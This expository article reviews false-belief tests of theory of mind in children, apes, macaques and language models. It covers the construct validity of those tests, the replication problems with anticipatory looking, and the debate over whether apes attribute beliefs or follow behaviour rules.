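# False-belief tests as measures of theory of mind in apes and language models, and what the social brain hypothesis predicts about scale

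## False-belief tests and what makes a test valid

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states such as knowledge, desires and beliefs to others and to use them to predict behaviour. The usual test is a false-belief test, in which the subject has to predict what a character with a mistaken belief will do. The correct prediction follows from that belief rather than from the facts. Psychologists developed the standard test for young children in the early 1980s. Researchers later adapted it for apes and, more recently, gave written versions to language models. Some subjects of each kind pass, but researchers disagree about what a pass shows, and it may well show different things in a child, an ape and a language model.

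According to the social brain hypothesis, the demands of life in complex groups drove the evolution of large brains in primates. If that is right, larger language models, or larger groups of them, might also be better at working out what others think.

### Sarah and the videotapes

The term "theory of mind" comes from work on a chimpanzee. Premack and Woodruff (1978) wrote that an individual has a theory of mind if it "imputes mental states to himself and others". They called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and anyone who infers them can use them to make predictions.

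Their subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee who had learned a simplified visual language, had done cognitive tests five days a week for ten years and had watched a good deal of television. She saw four thirty-second videotapes of a man in a cage trying to reach bananas that were too high, outside the bars, behind a box, or behind a box loaded with cement blocks. The trainer froze the tape on its last five seconds, gave Sarah two photographs, one of which showed the man doing what would solve the problem, and left the room while she chose. She was right 21 times out of 24, and all three errors were on the problem with the cement blocks.

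A second set of tapes showed problems unrelated to food. The actor was locked in a cage, shivering next to a heater that had gone out, trying to play an unplugged phonograph, or trying to wash a floor with a hose that was not attached to the tap. Sarah matched the key, the burning paper wick, the plugged-in cord and the attached hose to the right tapes without a mistake. When she had to choose between closer alternatives, such as an intact, a twisted or a broken key, she made one error in twelve.

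Premack and Woodruff thought that Sarah understood what the actor wanted and assumed that he knew how to get it. They considered three other explanations. They ruled out simple matching of objects in the photograph to objects on the screen, because a key looks nothing like a man struggling with a cage door. She might have been completing a familiar sequence of events, and they conceded that the first experiment could not exclude this. Or she might have been choosing what she would do herself in the actor's place, which they called empathy. To test for empathy, they filmed the banana problems again with Keith, her favourite trainer, and with an acquaintance she did not seem to like, whom they called Bill. They offered her photographs of success and of mishap. She chose success for Keith in all eight trials and for Bill in two of eight.

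That counts against the empathy reading, but it is weak evidence about belief. Sarah may just have enjoyed the picture of Bill falling over a box. A more relevant test used a four-year-old girl and a woman facing the same six tasks, to see whether Sarah expected them to know different things. Sarah chose the correct solution five times out of six for each. Premack and Woodruff called the result indeterminate, partly because they remembered afterwards that children of four and a half can do all six tasks.

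### Why the belief has to be false

In all these tests, Sarah and the actor could agree about the facts. A key opens the cage whatever the man inside believes, so a chimpanzee who knows about keys can pick the right photograph without thinking about the man's mind. Critics noticed this immediately. In *Do Apes Read Minds*, the philosopher Kristin Andrews recounts that Jonathan Bennett, Daniel Dennett and Gilbert Harman, commenting separately on the study, each proposed a test in which the subject must predict what someone will do when that person would act differently from the subject.

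The lasting version of the test came from Dennett's (1978) three-page commentary, *Beliefs about Beliefs*. According to Andrews, Dennett modeled it on the Punch and Judy puppet show. Punch is about to push a box over a cliff, thinking Judy is inside. The children in the audience squeal with delight because they saw her climb out while his back was turned. For a chimpanzee, Dennett suggested letting the animal watch someone move a banana from one box to another while the experimenter is away. When the experimenter comes back to fetch the banana, an animal with a theory of mind should expect the experimenter to go to the wrong box.

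When a person has a true belief about where a banana is, a subject who tracks only the banana's location can correctly predict where the person will look. But if the person falsely believes the banana is in the empty box, its present location gives the subject no reason to predict that the person will look there.

Bennett (1978), in *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition*, wanted the experimenter to vary what the actor had seen, for instance by turning a key while he was looking away. Bennett also argued that the chimpanzee could in principle use purely behavioural reasoning to make a prediction from what she has seen, so crediting her with beliefs about beliefs makes sense only if the behavioural reasoning would be far more complicated. It is not obvious that the false-belief test meets this condition, because a short behaviour rule, meaning a regularity about conduct such as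 "agents search where they last saw the object", gives the right answer.

Dennett also saw a practical difficulty in finding out what a chimpanzee expects. According to *An Intellectualist Fossil*, an episode of the podcast Neurodiving with Dennett as guest, he thought the test should not rely on verbal questions, because the answers would be impossible to interpret, and that researchers should look for spontaneous behaviour like the children's laughter. However, the psychologists who took up the idea used verbal questions.

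### The tests for children

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the first false-belief test in 1983. In their unexpected-transfer test, a puppet called Maxi puts away some chocolate and leaves. His mother moves it while he is out. When Maxi comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Maxi will look for it. According to the abstract, reprinted in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, the study used two such stories with children aged three to nine. None of the three-year-olds pointed to the original place in both stories, while 57% of those between four and six did, and 86% of those between six and nine. Andrews reports that Wellman and colleagues later pooled 178 studies and found that children generally pass at about four.

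Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith simplified the story in 1985, and theirs became the standard version. Sally, a doll, puts her marble in a basket and goes out. Anne, another doll, moves it to a box. The child is then asked where Sally will look for her marble. The experimenters also asked where the marble really was and where it had been at the beginning, to check that the child had followed the story. All the children answered both of these questions correctly. On the belief question, 23 of 27 typically developing preschoolers (85%) and 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome (86%) chose the basket, against 4 of 20 autistic children (20%). On average, the autistic children were older and had higher verbal ability than the other two groups, so general delay could not explain the gap. This result led to the view that autism is a deficit in theory of mind. The hosts of Neurodiving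 call that view a myth and trace it to the verbal questions that Dennett had warned against.

The unexpected-contents test uses a misleading container instead of a change of place. The experimenter shows the child a tube of Smarties, a brand of sweets, and asks what is in it. The child says Smarties. The experimenter then reveals that the tube holds pencils, closes it, and asks what another child, who has not looked inside, will think it holds. Three-year-olds tend to say pencils. Many of them also say pencils when asked what they themselves had thought a minute earlier, so it is hard to attribute the error to a poor grasp of the other child's situation. In *Three-year-olds' difficulty with false belief* (1987), Perner, Susan Leekam and Wimmer tested three simpler explanations: that the children forget the facts, that they do not see why anyone would expect sweets, or that they misunderstand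 the question. They argued that the difficulty was with the concept of belief itself.

Each test has a true-belief control, a matched version in which the character knows the facts, so the right answer changes. In the Sally-Anne control, Sally stays and watches Anne move the marble, so the right answer is the box. In the tube control, the other child looks inside first, so the right answer is pencils. Without the control, a subject could score perfectly on the Sally-Anne story by always naming the first place mentioned.

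| How the subject answers | False-belief version | True-belief control |
|---|---|---|
| Names the place where the marble is | Wrong | Right |
| Names the place where the marble was first | Right | Wrong |
| Names the place where Sally last saw it | Right | Right |
| Works out what Sally believes | Right | Right |

The control separates the first two habits from the last. It does nothing about the third, which is the behaviour rule again.

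The number of hiding places also matters. *Children do not understand concept of others having false beliefs* (Medical Xpress, 2021) describes work in which psychologists gave children a Maxi story with three boxes. When there are only two, a child can pass without knowing what Maxi believes, by reasoning that he did not see the move and so will pick the wrong box. A third box means the child has to know which wrong box Maxi has in mind. Their evidence suggests that children do not reliably manage this until six or seven. This is a minority position, since the field has long put the age at four, but the two-box design has this weakness whichever age is right.

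### Who takes which test, and how to score a program

Children, apes and language models take different versions of the false-belief test, though people often talk as if they all took the same one. The standard version, made for children, is a story followed by a question. Apes cannot follow the story or answer the question, so researchers built wordless versions for them. Many of these rely on anticipatory looking, a record of where the subject looks before an actor moves. Language models mostly get the children's version as text. Almost all their tests use verbal questions, which Dennett warned against when he proposed the idea behind the test for chimpanzees.

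A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a passage. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and it writes by picking one, adding it to the passage and repeating. Developers then train most models further to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

There are two ways to score a language model on a false-belief story. One is to mark the answer it writes. This is close to how a psychologist scores a child, and it lets the model reason in writing before answering. But a model can lose the mark for a correct answer if it gives it in the wrong format. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard sets of test items) for language models and found that 81.3% marked at least some answers by exact match with a key, 17.1% used a second language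 model as a judge for at least part of the marking, and 13.0% used human raters.

The other way skips the written answer and uses the probabilities. The experimenter ends the story with an unfinished sentence, "Sally will look for the marble in the", and compares two continuations:

log odds = ln [ P(basket) / P(box) ]

Suppose the model gives "basket" a probability of 0.60 and "box" 0.20. The ratio is 3 and the log odds are about 1.1. Positive log odds mean the model favours "basket", negative log odds mean it favours "box", and zero means it has no preference. Suppose that in the true-belief control the probabilities are 0.10 and 0.70, which gives log odds of about −1.9. The difference between the two versions, roughly 3, is more informative than either number alone, because a model might favour "basket" just from seeing that word more often in the story. Log odds can reveal small shifts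 that a written answer hides. But calculating them requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies do not always give, and they don't capture any reasoning the model would have done in writing.

### Right answers for the wrong reason

In the early 1900s, a retired teacher in Berlin named Wilhelm von Osten exhibited a horse, Clever Hans, that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. A commission looked for trickery and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then had people ask questions they did not know the answers to, and Hans mostly failed. He also failed when he could not see the questioner. Pfungst worked out that questioners tensed and leaned forward as the tapping began, then moved their heads very slightly when the count reached the right number, all without realising it. Hans stopped tapping when he saw the head movement.

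This is why Sarah's trainer left the room. But removing the cue is not enough to make a test valid. In the same set of commentaries, Bennett pointed out that an experiment on chimpanzee communication could be free of Clever Hans errors and still show something other than what the experimenter claimed.

Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the ability its users say it measures. Hans's arithmetic test had almost none. Bean and colleagues list several kinds of evidence relevant to construct validity, and the false-belief test does better on some than on others.

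A test has content validity if its tasks represent all the important aspects of the ability it measures. The Sally-Anne test is narrow by this standard because it covers only one belief about where one object is. Premack and Woodruff counted purpose, knowledge, doubt, guessing, pretending and liking among the states that people attribute to one another.

Convergent validity, or agreement with other tests of the same ability, is good among the verbal tests. Leslie, German and Polizzi (2005) note that children's scores on the different forms were closely related in dozens of studies. Wordless tests agree less well with the verbal ones. Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported in 2005 that fifteen-month-old infants looked longer when an actor reached for an object where she could not have known it was, as if they had expected her to act on her false belief. Either children understand belief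 more than two years before they can pass the verbal test, or the two kinds of test measure different things. Andrews takes the second view. Other laboratories have had mixed success in repeating the infant results.

A test has discriminant validity if its scores do not track abilities it was not meant to measure. False-belief scores also track self-control. A child who knows where the marble is has to resist pointing to it, and children with better self-control in general do better on the test. Perner and Lang combined several studies of this link in 2000 and found a large effect size of 1.08. A three-year-old might therefore fail because of poor self-control. A language model's score is more likely to be affected by familiarity with the story, since the Sally-Anne test appears in many textbooks and articles, and Bean and colleagues warn that reused test material may turn up in a model's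 training text.

A test has predictive validity if its scores predict what the subject does in other situations. Children who fail the false-belief test are often quite good at anticipating what people will do. Andrews describes eighteen-month-olds who hand an experimenter food that she likes and they don't, and two-year-olds who correctly predict whether a boy looking for his rabbit will keep searching, based on what he has just found. The worry about language models is the opposite, that a model may name the right container but fail to use the belief when it has to act. Current benchmarks give little help in checking this. Fewer than a tenth of those that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks, and only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity.

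## What apes and monkeys do in false-belief tests

Dennett's banana proposal called for an animal that would show what it expected without being asked. The first false-belief test for apes had them choose between containers, and they failed. Apes kept failing tests of that kind for more than a decade. Then, in 2016 and 2017, researchers reported that apes had passed two tests in which they did not have to choose food for themselves. One of the two relies on anticipatory looking, a measure that later studies with human toddlers have raised doubts about.

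### Failures in games with food

Call and Tomasello (1999), in *A nonverbal false belief task*, tested seven chimpanzees and orangutans and 28 children aged four and five. One adult hid a reward in one of two identical containers. The subject could not see which, but a second adult could, and tried to help by marking the container she believed held the reward. Control trials showed that the subjects knew how to use the marker. In the false-belief trials, the first adult swapped the containers while the second was away, so she came back and marked the wrong one. A subject who understood the second adult's mistake would choose the other container. Five-year-olds did this readily, but the apes did not.

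The apes may have failed because the game was cooperative. Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008) point out in *Chimpanzees know what others know, but not what they believe* that most of the early negative results came from experiments in which chimpanzees had to communicate with helpful humans. In one of these, young chimpanzees begged for food from a person whose head was covered by a bucket. Fieldworkers' stories of apes outwitting each other mostly involved competition, so Brian Hare, Call and Tomasello set low-ranking chimpanzees against dominant ones in a contest for hidden food. The subordinates went for the food if the dominant animal had not seen where it was, and stayed away otherwise. But they behaved the same way whether the dominant animal had seen nothing or had seen the food before it was moved.

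Kaminski, Call and Tomasello tested knowledge and false belief with the same game. In the knowledge version, two chimpanzees sat on opposite sides of a table, and the experimenter hid food under two of three cups. The subject saw both pieces being hidden, but the rival saw only one. If the rival then chose first, out of the subject's sight, it had probably taken the piece it knew about, so the subject's best choice was the other one. The ten subjects more often chose the piece the rival hadn't seen when the rival went first than when they went first themselves. The effect was small. Excluding choices of the empty cup, the published trial counts give about 59% when the rival went first and 50% when the subject did. But eight of the ten chose the unseen piece on the first trial. The comparison also rules out a simpler explanation, that the chimpanzees avoided any food a rival had looked at,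 because that would have affected their choices just as much when they went first.

In the false-belief version, eight chimpanzees competed for a piece of banana under one of the three cups. Each also had a piece of apple under a cup of its own that the rival could not reach. Both animals watched the banana go in. The experimenter then took it out and either put it back or moved it to another cup, sometimes while the rival watched and sometimes behind a screen that blocked only the rival's view. The rival always chose first, and the subject never saw what it took.

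| What the experimenter did with the banana | Did the rival see? | Where the rival should look | Best prize left for the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put it back | Yes | The right cup | Apple |
| Moved it | Yes | The right cup | Apple |
| Put it back | No | The right cup | Apple |
| Moved it | No | The old cup | Banana |

A subject who tracks beliefs should try for the banana only in the last case. The chimpanzees tried for it more often whenever the screen had blocked the rival's view (p = 0.006, meaning that chance would produce a difference this large about six times in a thousand), whether or not the banana had moved. They seem to have registered that the rival had missed something, without working out what the rival still believed. Twenty children aged six, playing for toys, did tell the last two cases apart, while twenty aged three mostly took the safe prize and ignored what their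 rival had seen.

The six-year-olds passed, and the chimpanzees coped with a very similar game about knowledge, so the apparatus probably doesn't explain the chimpanzees' failure. The small sample is a bigger concern, because with eight animals and six trials each per condition, the study could easily have missed a modest difference between the last two cases. The effect of knowledge was itself modest. Kaminski and colleagues left the explanation open. Chimpanzees might be unable to represent beliefs at all. They might be able to, but find it even harder than young children do to set aside their own knowledge of where the food is. Or an understanding of belief might take years of conversation to develop, which no chimpanzee has.

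Carla Krachun and colleagues made the original hiding game competitive in *A competitive nonverbal false belief task for children and apes* (2009). A human rival saw where the reward was hidden, then left or turned around while the experimenter switched the containers. The rival then returned and tried to reach the wrong one. Children of about five understood the mistake and took the other container, but chimpanzees and bonobos did not. According to Krupenye and Call, in *Theory of mind in animals*, results like these suggested that apes could follow what others want, see and know, but could not represent what others believe.

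### The same answer from monkeys

Rhesus macaques failed a false-belief test in which they only had to watch. Marticorena and colleagues (2011) used Onishi and Baillargeon's looking-time method for infants. When the experimenter knew which box held a lemon, the monkeys looked longer if she searched the wrong one, so they had evidently expected her to search the right one. In the false-belief version, as Yale Scientific describes it, the experimenter watched the lemon roll into one box, then a screen covered her face while the lemon rolled into the other. The monkeys then looked equally long whichever box she searched.

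The monkeys expected her neither to find the lemon nor to go to the old box. Kaminski and colleagues had found the same pattern in chimpanzees, but here neither the difficulty of choosing nor the temptation of food can explain it, because the monkeys had no choice to make. The knowledge version shows that they were following events.

### King Kong and the haystacks

Krupenye, Kano and colleagues were the first to report that apes had passed a false-belief test, in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (2016). They adapted a film test for two-year-olds that Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra had published in 2007, and rewrote the story to hold an ape's attention. The apes watched the film on a monitor while an infrared eye tracker recorded their gaze. Most sipped diluted grape juice from a tube, which kept their heads fairly still.

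In the first film, a man stands between two large haystacks with openings. He looks into both and turns his back. A person in a King Kong costume comes in and hits him. The man runs through a door, grabs a long stick, and comes out in time to see King Kong hide in one of the haystacks. He walks up the middle, pauses, and hits that haystack. King Kong runs away. The same thing then happens with the other haystack. An ape can learn from these two scenes that King Kong may hide in either haystack and that the man hits the one where King Kong is.

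In the test scene, the man comes out without his stick and watches King Kong hide in, say, the left haystack. For half of the apes, King Kong then moves to the right haystack while the man watches, and the man goes to fetch his stick. For the other half, the man leaves first and misses the move. In both versions, King Kong runs away while the door is shut. The man comes back with his stick and walks up the middle. Both haystacks flash once, with a ringing sound, to prompt the ape to look at one of them, and the film stops before the man strikes.

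The researchers recorded which haystack each ape looked at first during the 4.5 seconds when the man was approaching. An ape that expects him to act on his belief should look where he last saw King Kong, which is on the right in the first version and on the left in the second. The two versions help rule out simpler habits, because apes that looked at the last place King Kong hid would do well on the first version and badly on the second, and apes that looked at the first place he hid would do the reverse.

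BioEd Online's *Apes can tell when you've been duped* explains that the researchers removed King Kong before the test partly to stop the apes from expressing their own beliefs about where he was. If he were still inside a haystack, an ape might look at it just because it knew he was there. With both haystacks empty, an ape's own knowledge gives it no reason to look at one rather than the other. This makes a correct look easier to interpret, but it also makes the test easier than the Sally-Anne test, where the marble is still in the box.

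A second film used the same design with a different story. King Kong steals a stone from the man, who is behind a mesh wall, and hides it under one of two boxes.

| Film | Apes tested | Looked at neither place | Looked first where the man believed the object to be | Looked first at the other place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haystacks | 40 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Stone and boxes | 30 | 8 | 17 | 5 |

The haystack result alone is not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.098), but the stone result is (p = 0.016). For the 29 apes that saw both films, the combined result is strong (p = 0.001). The apes did about equally well on the two versions of each film, so neither simple habit explains where they looked.

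Krupenye and colleagues also tried to avoid the kind of cue that had misled people about Clever Hans. During filming, the man kept his eyes on a marker halfway between the two places, and in the haystack film he wore a cap. The researchers then showed only the final approaches to twelve adults who did not know the story, and the adults could not guess which side he was heading for.

The same supplementary material gives reasons for caution. When the researchers showed the haystack film to the same apes again, with the versions switched, 19 looked first at the correct side and 12 at the other, which could easily be chance (p = 0.28). They also made a film with the roles reversed, so that King Kong did the searching. It was uninformative because 28 of 41 apes looked at neither haystack, presumably because they kept watching King Kong. Orangutans contributed almost nothing to the haystack result,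 since only one of the seven looked at either side. Bugnyar (2017), in *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks*, notes that the failure to find species differences may reflect low statistical power.

Krupenye and colleagues concede that an ape could produce the same looks by following a behaviour rule about where agents last saw things. They argue that, at minimum, apes can anticipate that someone will search for an object where he last saw it, even when the apes know it has gone. Cecilia Heyes has proposed that general processes of attention and memory, which she calls submentalizing, could also produce results like these.

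### Helping someone open the wrong box

When the film results came out, the psychologist Amanda Seed told Science News that nobody had yet shown apes acting on what they knew about false beliefs (*Chimps, other apes take mind reading to humanlike level*). Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues (2017) reported an experiment that comes closer to showing this (*Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task*). They ran it before the film study, with 23 chimpanzees, five bonobos and six orangutans at Leipzig Zoo.

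The apes first learned to unlock two boxes by sliding a bolt, which earned them a grape whether or not the box was empty. In the test, an experimenter put an object in one of the boxes and left. An assistant moved it to the other box and locked both. The experimenter came back, tugged at the box where he had put the object, failed to open it and made a helpless gesture. He then pushed both boxes within the ape's reach and bent his head to avoid cueing the ape. In the true-belief condition he did the same things, but he had come back in time to watch the assistant move the object.

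The right way to help depends on what he believes. If he missed the move, he is tugging at the box because he thinks the object is inside, so a helpful ape should unlock the other box. If he saw the move, he must want the empty box open for some other reason, so the ape should unlock the empty one. The apes chose the box with the object in 76.5% of false-belief trials and 53.1% of true-belief trials, a significant difference (p = 0.015). They got a grape at the end of every trial whichever box they chose, and their choices did not change over the six trials, so they were probably not learning which box to choose.

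Buttelmann and colleagues tested 29 of the same apes again to check whether they might have been using a simpler idea, that a person who doesn't know where his object is must be looking for it. In one condition, the experimenter left while the assistant was still holding the object, so he came back with no particular belief about where it was. The apes chose the box with the object in 50.1% of these trials, compared with 72.0% in a new false-belief condition (p = 0.027). They therefore distinguished ignorance from false belief, which the chimpanzees had failed to do in the banana game.

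The true-belief result is the weak point. The apes should have favoured the empty box, as eighteen-month-old children did in an earlier version of the test, but they chose at random. Buttelmann and colleagues suggest that it is hard to make sense of someone who wants to open an empty box, and note that sixteen-month-olds also chose at random. Even if they are right, only half of the predicted pattern appeared. The conditions also differed in more than the experimenter's belief. In the false-belief conditions, the assistant behaved furtively and kept glancing at the door, which may have drawn the apes' attention to the object and the box it went into. The published procedure describes no such behaviour in the true-belief or ignorance conditions.

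### Silencing part of a macaque's brain

In 2020, Hayashi and colleagues tested macaques again, this time using anticipatory looking. The monkeys tended to look towards the place where a mistaken actor would go, which the 2011 results gave no reason to expect. To test which part of the brain this depended on, the researchers gave neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the front of the brain, an artificial receptor that allowed a drug to silence them. With these neurons silenced, the monkeys no longer showed this bias, although they could still follow objects by sight and from memory.

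The location makes sense, because the medial frontal cortex is among the areas that researchers link with attributing mental states to others (Ferrucci, Nougaret and colleagues, 2021, *Dedicated Representation of Others in the Macaque Frontal Cortex*). The experiment is better evidence than a gaze record alone, because it shows that the bias was not just a by-product of tracking the object. But it doesn't show what the silenced neurons had been doing. A monkey might need the same region just to remember where the actor last saw the object and expect him to go there.

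### Why looking and helping may be easier than choosing

In the banana game, a chimpanzee has to remember where the banana is, keep track of what its rival saw, work out which cup the rival has probably taken from, and conclude from this whether the banana is still there. If it concludes that the banana is gone, it has to settle for the apple. An ape watching the haystack film may only have to remember where the man last saw King Kong and look there, and it loses nothing if it looks in the wrong place.

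Self-control, which also affects children's scores, may be the most important difference. Kaminski and colleagues note that chimpanzees have less of it than young children do. Understanding the other person's belief was a way to get food in the tests that apes had failed, but in the film and helping tests they got the juice or the grape whether or not they understood it. Buttelmann and colleagues think that this may have left the apes less distracted. They add that helping draws on apes' skill at working out what a person is trying to do.

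They reject the idea that the old tests failed because apes had to predict behaviour. In most of those tests, the other person had already placed the marker or reached for a container before the ape had to choose.

*Great apes use self experience to anticipate* (Kano et al., 2019) reports that apes passed another test, which used a barrier. It describes the tests apes have passed as adaptations of "minimally demanding" ones for infants. Apes may understand belief but be unable to show it in harder tests. Or they may have a more limited ability that guides where they look and how they help, but is no use when they have to plan around a rival. Krupenye and colleagues allow for both explanations. The macaques' failure in 2011 is hard to reconcile with the first, because their test was about as undemanding as a test can be.

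### How reliable is anticipatory looking?

The toddler study behind the ape films has not replicated. Southgate, Senju and Csibra had analysed where twenty two-year-olds looked, and most looked where an actor with a false belief would be expected to go. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues, including Southgate and Csibra, repeated the study in Copenhagen and Budapest with 160 toddlers and the original film (*A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, 2021). Their preregistered analysis followed the original rules and included only toddlers who had paid attention and had looked the right way in the second practice scene, where the actor knows where the ball is. Of the 49 children who remained, 22 (45%) looked first to the correct side in the test.

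In the practice scene, where the actor had a true belief, only 54% of the 90 toddlers who were attentive enough to be included looked the right way. Kampis and colleagues conclude that the film does not reliably get toddlers to anticipate anything, so the toddlers' failure in the false-belief scene doesn't show whether they understand belief. They also suspect that the original study's rule for including children had selected some who just happened to look the right way.

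The same check raises doubts about the ape results. In the second practice scene of the haystack film, 18 apes looked first at the correct haystack and 15 at the wrong one, which is about the toddlers' rate. For the stone film, the figures were 16 and 10. The apes were no better at predicting what the man would do when his belief was true than when it was false, although true beliefs should be easier. Krupenye and colleagues say that the apes needed the practice scenes to get used to an unfamiliar story. But when the same apes saw the haystack film a second time, 15 looked first at the correct haystack in that scene and 16 at the wrong one.

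Even so, 37 of the apes' 52 first looks in the test scenes of the two films went to the correct place, while the toddlers did no better than chance. Kampis and colleagues say that their result does not cancel positive results from other primates. The films were different, and a fight with King Kong may give an ape more reason to look ahead than a puppet hiding a ball gives a toddler. Kampis and colleagues also cite work by Wang and Leslie that supports the decision to remove King Kong before the test. In that work, children and adults looked to the correct place when the object had left the scene, but not when it was still there in the other location. Adults know what a mistaken person will do, so in the second case where they looked did not reflect what they knew.

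A much larger project, ManyBabies 2, used new films and an easier question. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) compared where people looked when an actor knew where something was and when the actor did not. The 703 adults looked in clearly different ways in the two cases. The 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not show the difference the researchers had predicted. This failure is harder to dismiss than the one in 2021, because toddlers in pilot studies had anticipated what an actor would do to reach a goal. The researchers still could not say whether the toddlers lacked the ability or just failed to show it.

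The adult result means that anticipatory looking can detect sensitivity to what another person knows, but the toddler result means that it may also miss it, since children of that age do distinguish knowledge from ignorance in some other tests. An ape or monkey that fails to look ahead may therefore understand more than the test shows. Positive results from small samples should be treated with equal caution. The original toddler finding came from 20 children, and the stronger of the two ape film results came from 22 apes.

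The toddler failures are a bigger problem for the argument that apes deserve the same credit as human infants because they pass the same test. Bugnyar relied on this comparison when he suggested that, by the logic of the infant studies, three species of ape have an implicit understanding of belief. If two-year-olds do not reliably pass, matching them shows very little, and the ape film results have to be judged on their own. The helping task is less affected because it does not depend on gaze, but it is not fully independent evidence, since 20 of its 34 apes also took part in the film study. Josep Call co-authored all of these ape false-belief studies, including the failures, so it is hard to accuse him of looking only for success. Still, a pass from an outside laboratory with different apes would add more than another one from Leipzig.

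## Whether apes that pass attribute beliefs or follow behaviour rules

Testing more apes in more laboratories could establish whether the pattern in where apes look during the King Kong films is real, but not what produces it. An ape that attributes a false belief to the man would look at the same haystack as an ape that follows a behaviour rule. Some psychologists think nearly every experiment on apes leaves this ambiguity.

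### The logical problem

Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, start from something that both sides accept, which is that chimpanzees form general categories of behaviour. A chimpanzee that has seen others purse their lips and bristle doesn't need to store each case separately. It can form a category, roughly "threat display", and expect a charge or a blow to follow. Povinelli and Vonk call this behavioural abstraction. The rest of the argument goes like this:

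1. Nobody can observe a mental state directly. An ape that works out what another animal has seen must start from something it can observe, such as which way the animal was facing when the food went down.
2. The ape must therefore already detect that cue and recognise it from one occasion to the next.
3. An ape that can do this can also connect the cue to what animals do next, through learning or through an inherited disposition.
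4. Going straight from cue to action gives the same prediction as going from cue to mental state to action.
5. The ape's response therefore can't show which route it took.

Povinelli and Vonk applied this to the contests in which low-ranking chimpanzees avoided food that a dominant animal had seen. One reading is that the subordinate thinks the dominant saw the food, so knows where it is, so will go for it. The other is that the subordinate thinks only that the dominant was facing the food, so will go for it. In one control, the experimenters replaced the dominant animal that had watched the hiding with another that had not, and the subordinate became bolder. The subordinate could have done this by keeping track of who had been there and facing the food, without keeping track of who knew where it was. Povinelli and Vonk thought that better controls of this kind would never help, because each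 would lead to another.

Scientific American's *Chimps May Be Capable of Comprehending the Minds of Others* quotes an email in which Carla Krachun and Robert Lurz, who both study theory of mind in primates, raised the same problem for the King Kong films. Their rule was that agents search for things where they last saw them. An ape using this rule would expect the man to search the second haystack if King Kong moves there while the man is watching, and the first if King Kong moves after the man has left, so it would pass both versions of the film. A strict behaviour-reader could replace "saw", which may seem to attribute a mental state, with something like "faced, with nothing in the way".

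Povinelli and Vonk suggest why mind-reading can seem the natural explanation of apes' behaviour even if behaviour rules explain it well. The common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees may already have had behavioural abstraction, and humans may later have evolved a second system that explains the same behaviour by mental states. The two species would then act alike in many situations, and people would explain the behaviour of both by mental states. The argument doesn't show that this happened, but because it might have, an ape's behaviour looking like mind-reading to us is poor evidence that it is.

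### One belief or many rules

The usual reply to the behaviour-rule account is that attributing beliefs takes fewer rules. Suppose an ape has four cues to where a man thinks some food is: he looked at it, handled it, heard it rattle, or had it pointed out to him. Suppose the ape can also respond in four ways: by predicting where he will search, choosing which container to raid first, choosing which box to open for him, or deciding whether to show him anything. Linking each cue directly to each response takes 4 × 4 = 16 rules. Linking every cue to one intermediate state, "he thinks it's there", and that state to every response takes 4 + 4 = 8. With ten cues and ten responses, the numbers are 100 and 20. An ape with the intermediate state would also generalise better, because linking a new cue to that state would connect it to every response.

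Povinelli and Vonk accept that data could in principle favour mental states in this way, but deny that the chimpanzee data do. They argue that an ape that reads minds would still need the behavioural categories, so crediting it with beliefs about mental states only adds to what it must represent. They also point out that rejecting mind-reading doesn't mean returning to behaviourism. Both sides agree that chimpanzees form an internal representation between the cue and the response, but disagree about whether it represents a mental state or only a category of behaviour.

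The economy argument is strong against a long list of narrow rules but much weaker against one broad rule, and Krachun and Lurz's rule covers both King Kong films. The helping task is harder to explain with that rule. Buttelmann and colleagues had a man tug at a locked box, and the ape had to decide which box to open for him. The rule predicts that the man will go to the box where he last saw his object, but he is already there. To open the other box, the ape also has to work out that he wants the object and not the box. A second rule, that people who pull at the place where they last saw something want that thing, would explain this. Two rules are still few, so the economy argument can settle the question only if apes pass a much wider range of tests than they have so far.

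### Submentalizing and the green shirt

Heyes's submentalizing account doesn't require even a rule about agents, because the processes it relies on would work the same way if nobody were on the screen. *Submentalizing Cannot Explain Belief-Based Action Anticipation in Apes* (Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, 2017) quotes her explanation of the film in which King Kong hides a stone under one of two boxes. On her account, the ape sees the actor's bright green shirt and the stone's location together, and then the shirt disappears. When the shirt comes back, it reminds the ape of the scene as it was when the shirt was last there, including the box with the stone, and the ape looks at that box. The way the shirt was facing before it left might also steer the ape's gaze.

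On this account, the shirt is just a patch of colour that cues memory, so any green shape should work as well. The behaviour rule doesn't predict this. Heyes suggested testing the prediction by taking the agents out of the film, and Krupenye, Kano and colleagues did so in *A test of the submentalizing hypothesis* (2017). They replaced the man with a green semicircle and King Kong with a grey triangle. The stone moved as before, the semicircle left and returned when the man had, and at the end the flashing boxes slid towards the semicircle.

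| Film | Apes tested | First looked at the box where the stone was when the man or semicircle left | First looked at the other box | Looked at neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With actors | 30 | 17 | 5 | 8 |
| With shapes | 43 | 14 | 8 | 21 |

The apes followed the shapes closely but looked at the boxes less often at the end, and their preference for the predicted box (14 out of 22) was not significant (p = 0.28). Krupenye and colleagues conclude that memory cues are not enough to explain the original result. That conclusion is a little strong, because 14 out of 22 is not reliably different from the original 17 out of 22 either. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about half the time. The drop in looks at the boxes may mean that apes only anticipate what agents do, or that a sliding semicircle interests them less than a fight.

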